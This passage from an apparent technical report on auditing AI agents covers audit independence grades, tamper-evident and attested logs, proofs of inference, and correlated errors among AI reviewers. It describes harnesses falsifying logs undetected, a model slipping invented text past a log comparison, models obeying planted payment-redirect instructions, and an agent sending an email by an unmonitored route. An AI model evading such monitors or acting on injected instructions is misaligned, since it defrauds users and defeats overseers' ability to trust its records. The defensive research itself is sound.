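- The chance that it notices a fault that the agent missed, which is normally 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% or 85.9% for substrate grades 0 to 3. Fixed rules always catch the duplicate invoice at grade 3, and a tamper-evident log always reveals a rewrite.
- An evidence factor, which is 1 if the fault leaves a usable trace and 0 if it does not. The first two faults leave one in ordinary provider logs (grade 1), but the other two require tamper-evident records (grade 2).

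For the hidden instruction, configuration B gives 0.6 × 9.9% × 1, or 5.9%, and configuration C gives 0.9 × 85.9% × 1, or 77.3%. The table also includes configurations F and G, which both have an overall grade of 1.

| Configuration | P, S, E | Overall | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: self-report | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
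| B: internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| C: outside firm, different model, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| F: internal team, otherwise as C | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| G: regulator's auditor, different model, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all of these figures from inputs they chose, not from measurements of real audits. With other plausible inputs, the 5.9% for configuration B could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out any faults that the human auditors would find by themselves, so it probably understates what a good internal team can do. The zeros for configuration B are less sensitive to the inputs, because they follow from the assumption that ordinary provider logs contain no information about the last two faults.

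### Lowest, average or product

Three axes with four grades each give 64 possible combinations. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested several rules for reducing the three grades to a single score. For each combination, they compared each rule's score with the model's detection rate for the hardest fault to catch, because an attacker would choose that fault. They put the scores and detection rates on a common scale from 0 to 1, then counted how often each rule scored a combination too high or too low.

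| Rule | Too much credit | Too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three grades | 92.2% | 4.7% |
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Product of the three grades | 15.6% | 34.4% |

An audit with grades 3, 3 and 0 has a mean of 2 out of 3, or 0.67 on the common scale, but it would detect nothing because it has no usable evidence. Using the lowest grade as the score correctly gives 0, but this method can also overstate what an audit would detect. An audit with 1 on every axis scores 0.33, although it would never detect a rewritten log.

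The product gives too much credit least often, but this alone doesn't make it the best rule. A rule that gave 0 to every audit except a perfect one would never give too much credit, but would be useless for comparing the rest. Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer the lowest grade partly because it is easy to read. A grade of 1 means that the weakest axis is at level 1, whereas a product of 6 is hard to interpret.

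These percentages also follow from the chosen inputs. They are good evidence against treating an average as a measure of assurance, but weaker evidence against using it to rank audits. The rank correlation with the worst-case detection rate was 0.71 for the product, 0.69 for the lowest grade and 0.68 for the mean, so the three rules put the audits in nearly the same order. The model also assumes that self-review never reports a fault. When Ghanem and Al-Bander raised the chance that it does from zero to 20%, the mean ranked the audits better than the lowest grade did, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with 0.58.

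### What a grade of 1 can hide

Nineteen of the 64 combinations have an overall grade of 1. Their modeled detection rates for the hardest fault range from 0% for configuration G to 51.6% for configuration F. G has an excellent auditor but poor records, so two of the four faults leave nothing for the auditor to find. F has excellent records and a different model, but its auditors work for the company and may not report everything they find.

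A buyer who saw only "grade 1" could not tell these audits apart or know what to ask for. The company in F needs an outside auditor. The company in G needs better logs, and an even more independent auditor would not help. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require every audit report to publish all three grades and treat the overall grade as a summary.

Three numbers still don't show how much of the company the auditor examined. An audit of one minor agent could score 3 on every axis while a far riskier model in the same company went unexamined, which would be portfolio blindness again. The AALs cover this better because the higher levels require the auditor to examine the whole company.

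An audit report should therefore name the systems the auditor examined and the access the auditor had. It should then give the separate grades, with the lowest beside them for readers who need a single threshold. FIPS 140 certificates already do much the same, with a separate rating for each area.

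## Grading a single record

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit the evidence grade of the weakest record behind its conclusions, so somebody has to grade the records one by one. An assessor can work through seven questions:

1. Who wrote the record?
2. Whose key signed it, and who vouches for that key?
3. Does each entry contain the hash of the one before?
4. Has an outside witness signed the log?
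5. Did hardware attest the software that wrote it?
6. Is that attestation fresh?
7. Did a second writer record the same events?

The order of the questions matters because failing an early one undermines the answers to later ones. For example, a witness's signature is weak evidence if the witness is the operator under another name.

### The writer and the key

If a program outside the audited party's control wrote the record, the audited party could not have made up its contents when it was written. But other people may have handled the record before it reached the auditor, so Zhao's worksheet for the March email case lists who exported each log as well as who wrote it. The mail gateway wrote the delivery log, but the firm's IT team exported it and could have removed entries.

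A valid signature rules out changes by anyone without the signing key. It does not identify the signer, because anyone can generate a new pair of keys, sign a false log with the secret one and attach the public one. The assessor has to learn whose key it is from a source outside the record, such as a certificate the firm's identity team issued before the dispute began. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental format for records of AI decisions in which a public key declared only inside the record never counts as proof of authorship.

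The assessor must also check whether the owner has revoked the key, as firms do after a theft. If so, AIREP no longer treats the key's records as authenticated, even those dated before the revocation, because a thief can write any date. Even if the key is still good, the signer may have signed something false.

### Chains and witnesses

A hash chain prevents undetected edits to a few entries by anyone who cannot recompute and re-sign the rest, but the operator often can. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe the ledger in their own company's product, which chains its entries and signs them with a key that never leaves a key-management service. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. Only someone who had kept an earlier export would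 have evidence of the change, so a customer who saves a copy of the log every month partly serves as a witness.

With an outside witness, nobody can secretly change entries older than the witness's last signature. If the witness also signs the number of entries, as in AIREP, nobody can secretly cut entries off the end. A hash chain alone would not reveal such a cut, because a shortened chain still verifies. Entries newer than the last signature can still be changed secretly. Firm B's witnesses sign every hour, so Firm B could alter an entry for up to an hour after writing it.

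Abak requires the verifier to know who the witness is and to explicitly accept the witness as independent of the operator. Separate keys don't prove independence, because one company can hold both. An accepted witness may still be dishonest and sign conflicting versions of the log for two readers, who would find out only by comparing what they received or by consulting other witnesses.

### Attestation and freshness

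The checks on keys, chains and witnesses protect a log after it has been written. Hardware attestation applies earlier, and rules out a doctored logging program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies it to a funding agency that uses a language model to score proposals and wants to keep its scoring rules secret from applicants. If the attestation is valid, an outside auditor has good evidence that the agency ran the approved model with the approved rules, but not that the scores were fair.

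A machine's attestation supports a log entry only if the entry is linked to that machine. Otherwise an operator could attest a clean machine and submit a log from another. The simulated chip in Sokolov's trial made this link by signing the action's outcome together with the machine's measurements. The verifier labelled a fresh, matching measurement "attested", a mismatch "contested" and a replayed measurement "expired", and it rejected a false outcome outright.

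Anyone who controlled Sokolov's workstation could also have controlled the simulated chip. Sokolov also used an invented action record, a simplified verifier, and a made-up value instead of the hash of a real model. No follow-up study has used real hardware yet.

Another limit is that even real hardware would not let an auditor confirm an outcome by rerunning the model. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input may produce a different answer. The binding still shows that the original outcome belongs with this machine state.

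Freshness rules out replay, in which an operator reuses a measurement from when the machine was in order. A verifier can check freshness by sending a new random number each time, as in Sokolov's trial, or by using synchronised clocks or a shared marker that changes at set intervals. But a fresh measurement describes only one moment. If the firm attests its server at 10:00 and replaces the logging program at 10:01, the measurement provides no evidence about an email the agent sends at 10:02.

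### A second writer

A log can pass every check described so far even if its writer left out an event. In *Hearsay* (September 2026), Dai, Yang and colleagues tested how far a second writer solves this problem. The study concerns the harness, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools and normally also writes the log.

In all sixteen agent frameworks examined, the harness was the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the harness, and the other three kept an append-only log. These judgements came from a language model, based on the source code. A model from another company produced the same judgement for fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last.

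Dai and colleagues also ran the test in which a hash chain missed all 28 planted faults. They made one harness, aider, falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified every time because the harness computed the hashes from a log that was already false.

Logs can also be wrong without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the logs still looked complete. Attestation would not have helped, because the harness was running exactly as released.

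Perhaps a careful reader could spot a false log. To find out, Dai and colleagues made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs, such as removing an entry or turning a failed test into a passed one. Three language models and a human panel then judged each log without seeing its other version:

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
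| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human readers (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected the most alterations, but only by also flagging two in five of the unaltered logs. A stronger model might do better at detecting clumsy changes, but a cleanly removed entry leaves little in the log for any reader to find.

The models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the logs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A correct diagnosis from a model therefore does not show that the log behind it is sound.

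The second writer was a separate logging process, placed at two points that no harness can avoid. It kept a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, and of every process started or file changed on the machine. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log. Entries found only in the ledger had been omitted from the log, and entries found only in the log had been fabricated or rewritten.

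In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before 84 new runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented text flagged none of the 84 clean logs. In 15 of them, the search for omissions reported calls that SWE-agent really had dropped. An earlier test in five log formats caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are harder to judge. It flagged 37 of 115 clean logs with the exceptions named in advance, and one after the researchers extended the list of exceptions, partly based on those same logs.

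They also gave a model the rules and asked it to slip invented text past the comparison. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new wording, but got past the original check in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log. After a one-line fix that let each ledger sentence account for only one log sentence, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

A harness can give false information to the model as well as to the log, and that information then enters the second writer's record of messages between the harness and the model. The researchers created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it. The ledger still exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it had separately recorded the test program's exit code. An exit code is limited evidence, though, and would not reveal a change to the wording of a result.

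The ledger is also only as trustworthy as whoever runs it. For the 84 runs, the company that provided the model held its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every one matched the ledger. An operator would find it much harder to falsify both sets of records. The study covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so it doesn't show how well the comparison would work for an agent that runs for days.

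### Two scales for the results

Ghanem and Al-Bander define their four evidence grades by the tampering an auditor could detect:

| Tampering | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its own record | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator or host rewrites the log | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The provider rewrites the log after sealing it | No | No | Yes | Yes |
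| The provider fabricates the log before sealing it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone compromises the secure hardware | No | No | No | No |

To receive grade 3, a record's signature, attestation, and place in a witnessed log must all pass verification. Compromised hardware defeats even this grade, so Ghanem and Al-Bander call it the top of a bounded scale and not a guarantee.

AIREP sorts records into three classes:

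- Core: the record has the right structure and its hashes are consistent. A forger can easily produce a new record that meets this standard.
- Authenticated: the record also carries a valid signature, from a key that the verifier has accepted and nobody has revoked.
- Witnessed: an independent witness has also signed the recent state of the log, so nobody has cut or rewritten it up to that point.

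A record in any of these classes can still be false. Neither scale includes the seventh question, so a log can reach the top level of both without a second writer.

AIREP also distinguishes a failed check from one that nobody could carry out, for instance because the auditor had no list of revoked keys. A check that wasn't carried out never counts as a pass, so the record stays in the class below, and the verifier reports which check is missing.

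This rule is easy to break by accident. Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote an independent verifier for AIREP, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 test cases. In the remaining case, the key had been revoked, so Hillier's program stopped before checking the signature and reported it as not evaluated. The test package listed a pass as the expected result, which AIREP's maintainer accepted was wrong. Oswal and Cadeddu made a similar mistake with a field in their ledger's exports that states whether the export is complete. They now require the field to read "false" whenever the software cannot determine this.

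### What attested GPUs cost

Reaching grade 3 requires attested hardware or, as the technology matures, a cryptographic proof of what the model computed. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so attesting only a server's main processor would not cover the model's computation. Recent NVIDIA GPUs support attestation and can keep data encrypted on its way in and out. Google Cloud supports these GPUs in its protected virtual machines, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026).

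*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs with protection switched on and off. In a well-configured system, protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3%. The reduction was 30% to 40% for standard serving software in some configurations, and 10% to 13% for training. The researchers work for a confidential computing company, but they explain where the losses come from in enough detail for others to check.

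Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from communication with the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a simple test with 181 instructions per step, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the instructions into one submission cut the slowdown to 4%.

Busy servers also lose proportionally less. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites losses on the older H100 of 15.4% with one request at a time and 2.9% with 64. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead on the H200 also shrank as requests became longer and more numerous.

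With overhead this low, slowdown is no longer a strong reason to run high-stakes agents without attestation. It is harder to decide how far to trust the hardware. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure. An attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on how well the chip's secrets are protected from people who can touch it or observe it while it runs. If any of these fails, a grade 3 record becomes weaker evidence, even though the record itself hasn't changed.

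### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip maker. A company publishes a hash-like commitment to its model's weights, then computes a proof that those weights produced a given reply from a given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

In April 2026, Bicakci judged such proofs too expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved the computation of a 32-billion-parameter model over 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so it is practical for a disputed reply but not for every reply.

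The proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary model arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The company must also serve this version to its customers. The whole-number version's preferred next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. Each proof is about 141 megabytes and leaks a little information about the weights, so roughly 20,000 proofs would reveal them. Solberg therefore recommends the system to auditors of models whose weights are already public.

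Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg reports that it handles a model with 400.7 billion parameters at about 111 tokens per second on one GPU, with proofs of 18.8 megabytes. By default, though, each proof checks only one generated token. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server takes to process the same input.

Song's own system reduces the work of proving by checking only randomly chosen pieces of the computation, and it lets the company serve its model unchanged. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at the default limit, proving a reply from a very small model took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song expects companies to prove at most about 1% of their replies.

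*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter method, in which the company commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and reveals only a few. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4. An older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a 7-billion-parameter model's computation in full. The faster method gives less assurance, because a single check may miss a fault in the values that stay hidden.

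For the March claim, even a full proof would show only that a particular model wrote the text of an email. It would not show that a person approved the email or that the agent sent no others.

### Grading the three March logs

The two scales rank the logs of the March case in nearly opposite orders. The last column assumes that the firm had used AIREP's format.

| Log | Protection | Evidence grade | AIREP class |
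|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent signs and chains its entries, but no outsider holds a copy of the log's state | 0 | Authenticated if the auditor can confirm the key, otherwise Core |
| Grant log | The authorisation server writes it and signs each grant | 1 | The same, for each signed grant |
| Gateway log | The mail gateway writes it, with no signature that Zhao mentions | 1 | Core |

The agent log gets grade 0 because the agent could have written anything in it before signing. AIREP identifies the author but does not assign a lower class when the author has a motive to lie. An assessor who reports an AIREP class should therefore name the author beside it.

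If an outside email provider ran the gateway, the firm's staff could no longer rewrite the gateway log, but the log's grade would stay at 1 because the provider could. The scale has no step for this change, which may be the most useful improvement available for a customer who distrusts the firm.

A record with a low grade can still be useful evidence. Only the agent's own log identifies the agent as the sender of tx-23, the email sent to the press without a grant. The team behind the agent had no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself, so the entry is more believable than its grade of 0 suggests, unless somebody else planted it.

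The firm could bring the agent log up to the highest standard by running the logging program on attested hardware, tying each entry to a fresh measurement, and having outside witnesses sign the log. The log would then earn grade 3 and AIREP's Witnessed class. But in state E, where the gateway delivered four emails and the agent's log has three, the agent's log would still have three. If the agent sent the fourth by a route that the logging program did not monitor, the hardware correctly attested the program, but the program did not record the email. The missing email appears only in the gateway's log, which has a grade of 1, so an assessor who kept only the highest-graded record would miss it.

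## Combining records from several attesters

For tx-19, one of the March emails, the agent log, the grant log and the gateway log all record the same recipient and the same attachment hash. None has an evidence grade above 1. Three such records that agree can justify more reliance than any one of them, but only if no single mistake or act of tampering could have affected all three.

Records must also concern the same fact if they are to back each other up. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes that an AI agent may release software only after three separate services have signed statements. One confirms that the tests passed, another that two people approved the change, and the third that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can't forge these statements, because it doesn't hold the services' keys. But if a thief steals the scanner's key, the other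 two signatures will not expose a false scan result, because they cover only the tests and the approvals. A decision that needs every record is only as reliable as the weakest one.

### Counting the parties an attacker needs

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, offer a way to count independent records. For each record, the assessor lists every party that could remove or falsify it acting alone. The corruption-distinct count is the size of the smallest group that includes at least one party from every list, which is the fewest parties an attacker must corrupt to remove every attestation of the fact.

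For the recipient and attachment of tx-19, the count depends on who has access to the three logs:

| Arrangement | Agent log | Grant log | Gateway log | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate access | Agent team | Identity team | IT team | 3 |
| One administrator can alter everything | Agent team, administrator | Identity team, administrator | IT team, administrator | 1 |
| An outside provider runs the gateway | Agent team, administrator | Identity team, administrator | Provider | 2 |

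In the middle row, an attacker who bribes the administrator needs no one else's help, so the three witnesses count as one. Moving the gateway to an outside provider raises the count to two, but the gateway log's evidence grade stays at 1.

Each fact needs its own count. Only the grant log establishes that a person approved tx-19. The agent log only cites the grant, and the gateway records deliveries, so the count for the approval is 1 in every row.

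Copies of a record don't raise the count. If a country's sanctions list repeats a United Nations listing, corrupting the UN's list removes both. Several original records from the same source don't raise the count either, since a corrupt party can write as many as it likes. Pandey and colleagues therefore give each party one vote, however many records it issues. They also treat all records of unknown origin as coming from a single unknown party, so an operator that hides where its logs came from makes a favourable verdict harder to reach.

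### How many sources are enough

Suppose each source is under separate control and up to k of them may be corrupt. The auditor then needs more than 2k sources to be sure of getting the right answer. If one of two sources is corrupt, the two can report different recipients, and the auditor can't tell which is false. A third source breaks the tie. If two of four sources are corrupt, they can agree on a false recipient and produce another tie, so the auditor needs a fifth.

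The auditor needs fewer sources if abstaining is allowed. The auditor then accepts an answer only when all the sources agree on it, so a false answer gets through only if every source is corrupt. Having one more source than the number that could be corrupt prevents this, but a single corrupt source can block the verdict by disagreeing.

| Corrupt sources to allow for | Sources needed to keep the right answer | Sources needed to avoid a wrong one |
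|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |

When one party controls several sources, the auditor has to count every record that the corrupt parties could alter. For example, if one administrator controls two of five logs, corrupting that administrator can change two votes. Five logs are still enough, because the other three are a majority. If the administrator controls three logs, the vote may give the wrong answer.

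Pandey and colleagues call an agent's action feasible if it fits the instructions the user gave in advance and if corrupting at most k parties would explain every record that conflicts with it. They prove that, in general, a checker that must never approve a wrong action can approve an action only if it is the only feasible one.

For example, an order and a bank's reply might name Northwood as the payee, while an invoice names Norwood. If at most one party is corrupt, only Northwood is feasible, because Norwood would require both the order and the bank's reply to be false. If two may be corrupt, both names are feasible and the checker has to abstain. The proof resembles Zhao's argument about two histories with the same log, because the same records could have arisen whichever payee was the true one.

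A fact therefore cannot pass if its only source may be corrupt. If the account number appears only on the invoice, the agent needs something it trusts on other grounds, such as a list of accounts the firm approved beforehand.

The test of this approach covered five AI models, each handling 80 trial payments with five documents per payment. In 54 of the 80, one document contained a planted instruction to change the payment. Four of the five models took the attacker's value every time they read the tampered document alone. When those four models read all the documents together and acted on their own conclusions, they made the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of attacks. When software instead took a vote over five separate readings, no fraudulent payment went through, and the software held back at most 4% of the untampered payments. With 54 attacks per model, zero fraudulent payments is still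 compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

### How rare corroboration is

These methods need several independent sources, and Pandey and colleagues found that most facts don't have them. They examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists, where several authorities may list the same person or organisation. When they counted every list as a separate source, 22.7% had three or more sources. After they merged lists from the same jurisdiction or body, the share fell to 14.9%, and about three quarters had just one source. Even 14.9% is an upper bound, because authorities may rely on the same underlying information or coordinate their decisions.

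They also checked 450 software packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, for evidence of each package's source repository. About 16% appeared to have three independent records: the registry's entry, the SLSA build provenance, and a statement in the repository that it publishes the package. But GitHub's build service had produced all the provenance, and the repositories were also on GitHub. Someone who compromised a repository could forge both the provenance and the statement, so none of the 450 packages had three independent records. About 90% of the well-attested packages had two.

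Two records are still useful because if an attacker changes only the registry's entry, it will no longer match the repository. In a simulation of this attack, the checker accepted none of the malicious sources. It would not have stopped the TanStack malware, though, because that did come from TanStack's own pipeline.

Sanctions and software packages are relatively well documented, with published records of who issued what. But an AI company's internal decisions may leave only one record, so assessors should expect to rely often on single sources and to spend much of their effort protecting those sources.

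### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer without anyone corrupting them. For example, five AI models checking the March logs might all misread P-7 in the same way.

Statisticians have a formula for how much a group of similar opinions is worth. If n reviewers make errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

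independent reviewers. When r is 0, their errors are unrelated and the formula gives n. When r is 1, they always err together and the formula gives 1. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of reviewers is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r for nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors, r, was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

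The nine-judge panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

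Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with finer categories. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompts or training runs did not remove the shared errors. An auditor therefore cannot assume that models from different vendors are independent.

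Measuring r requires cases with known answers, which auditors often lack. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial substitute. The assessor gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "a grant covers this email" and "no grant covers this email". Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the models' shared error. The true amount may be much higher, because models can share a mistake without contradicting themselves. The method fails if the two claims aren't exact opposites.

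### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades before anyone used AI judges. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals warrant launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th, heavily tested version.

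Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. A later analysis by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that minor differences in how the teams worked would probably do little to prevent shared failures. However, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton showed that using several versions can improve reliability even when their failures are related.

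AI models now write much of the world's code, so the question of whether separately written programs fail independently has returned. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured whether AI-written programs were correct or looked different from each other, neither of which shows whether they fail on the same inputs. An auditor who compares AI reviewers has to look at which cases each one gets wrong, because two reviewers can word their findings quite differently and still miss the same violation.

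### Is there a limit to what more reviewers can catch?

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that adding reviewers built on the same components eventually stops helping. In their model, some faults defeat every such reviewer, perhaps because a hidden instruction works on the whole model family. If a fault is of this kind with probability g, and each reviewer independently misses any other fault with probability q, then all n reviewers miss a fault with probability g + (1 − g)qⁿ. The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the total never falls below g.

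Rounding Kohli's result to two effective votes implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, that correlation puts the floor, g, at 4.6%. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%, so in this model adding one independent reviewer to the first would catch more faults than adding any number of similar ones.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations, objected that a correlation between pairs of reviewers can't establish that a floor exists. Faults may simply vary in difficulty, with none impossible to catch. Such a model can match the same miss rate and correlation but predict very different results for larger panels:

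| Reviewers | All miss the fault, with a floor | All miss the fault, with varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The two models give identical results with fewer than three reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the objection and now describe 4.6% as the largest floor that fits the data. The true floor could be as low as zero. Even a test with three reviewers may not show whether there is a floor, because a floor of 1% would give 3.33%, very close to the 3.20% predicted without one.

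They also concede that the 1% figure for two fully independent reviewers is an ideal. Under their assumptions, 4.91% of faults would be missed by both an agent and an auditor that uses a different vendor's model. The figure falls to 1.41% for their top grade of separation, which combines models from several vendors with fixed rules.

Toeda's objection affects how best to spend an audit budget. If the floor is high, money for a sixth AI reviewer would be better spent on a human or a fixed rule, but if there is no floor, the sixth reviewer may be worth having. Finding out which is true of a particular set of reviewers requires testing panels of several sizes on planted faults.

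### Two-legged safety arguments

Auditors often combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results and a design review. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two legs to support a claim about its protection software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examines how much confidence a second leg adds.

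Two lines of evidence for a claim, or "legs", are independent if the doubt left by both together is the product of the doubts each leaves alone. If each leg alone leaves 10% doubt, two independent legs leave 1%. Such independence seems unlikely in practice, just as separately written versions of a program were unlikely to fail independently.

The case for a second leg is that more evidence of the same kind eventually stops reducing doubt. In their example, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided that the tests resemble real use. If there is a 1% chance that they don't, and the engineer cautiously assumes that the claim is false in that case, the total doubt is about 2%. More tests can reduce the half that comes from limited testing, but not the half that comes from doubt about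 whether the tests resemble real use. Similarly, checking more entries in the grant log can't reduce the doubt about whether the people named there gave the approvals.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probability model of a safety argument with two legs that can share a mistake. One leg is a series of tests without failures, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the proof is worthless, and the method for judging the test results is probably wrong too, because it may rest on the same misunderstanding.

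In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12. Together they left 0.045, which is a large improvement but still about three times the 0.014 that multiplying the doubts would give. In another example, errors in the specification and the test method were more likely to occur together. The tests alone left a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof reduced it only to 0.062.

Littlewood and Wright also found a case in which a second leg lowered confidence, even though it was favourable and would have raised confidence by itself:

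| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8001 |
| Successful proof only | 0.9659 |
| Successful tests only | 0.9996 |
| Both | 0.9671 |

With the numbers in this example, fewer than one program in a hundred would pass the proof against a correct specification, while every program would pass against a wrong one. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong, from about 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the proof. If the specification is wrong, the method for judging the tests is almost certainly wrong too, so the successful tests lose most of their value.

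The example is extreme, and Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce this result. They found it through a numerical search. The result depends partly on their cautious assumption that a wrong specification lets every program pass. In the same search, adding successful tests to a successful proof never lowered confidence.

Still, something similar could happen in an AI audit. Suppose a human auditor finds no violations in a sample of emails, and an AI reviewer then reports that all 5,000 emails comply. If a working reviewer would normally raise at least a few false alarms, a perfect result suggests that the AI reviewer isn't checking properly. If the cause is faulty instructions that the human also used to interpret P-7, the result should reduce confidence in the human's work too.

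### When agreement may raise a level

Agreement can justify a higher level for a finding than its best single record would earn, but only when all of these conditions hold:

- Every record bears on the same fact, and the auditor has matched them on details such as the recipient and the attachment's hash.
- The corruption-distinct count is greater than the number of corrupt parties that the relying party wants to allow for. If the finding must survive a disagreement, the count has to be more than twice that number.
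- Where people or models interpreted the records, someone has measured how often they make the same mistakes, or a fixed rule has repeated the check.
- The checks would probably have disagreed, or raised an alarm, if the claim were false.

Each record keeps its grade, and the auditor reports the count beside the grades. If an outside provider runs the gateway, records from two separate parties support the recipient and attachment of tx-19, so that finding can hold even if one party is corrupt. The grant log is still the only evidence of the approval. The March claim requires both the finding and the approval, so agreement between parties can't raise its overall level until a second party, such as an outside identity provider, also records the approvals.

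## When the records disagree

Independent records are useful partly because they can conflict. In state E of the March case, the mail gateway's log shows four emails from the agent's account and the agent's own log shows three. It is safer for an auditor to check every conflict with the same steps in the same order than to simply accept the record that looks more reliable, because some conflicts have trivial causes and others are the most important finding in the audit.

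### An order of work

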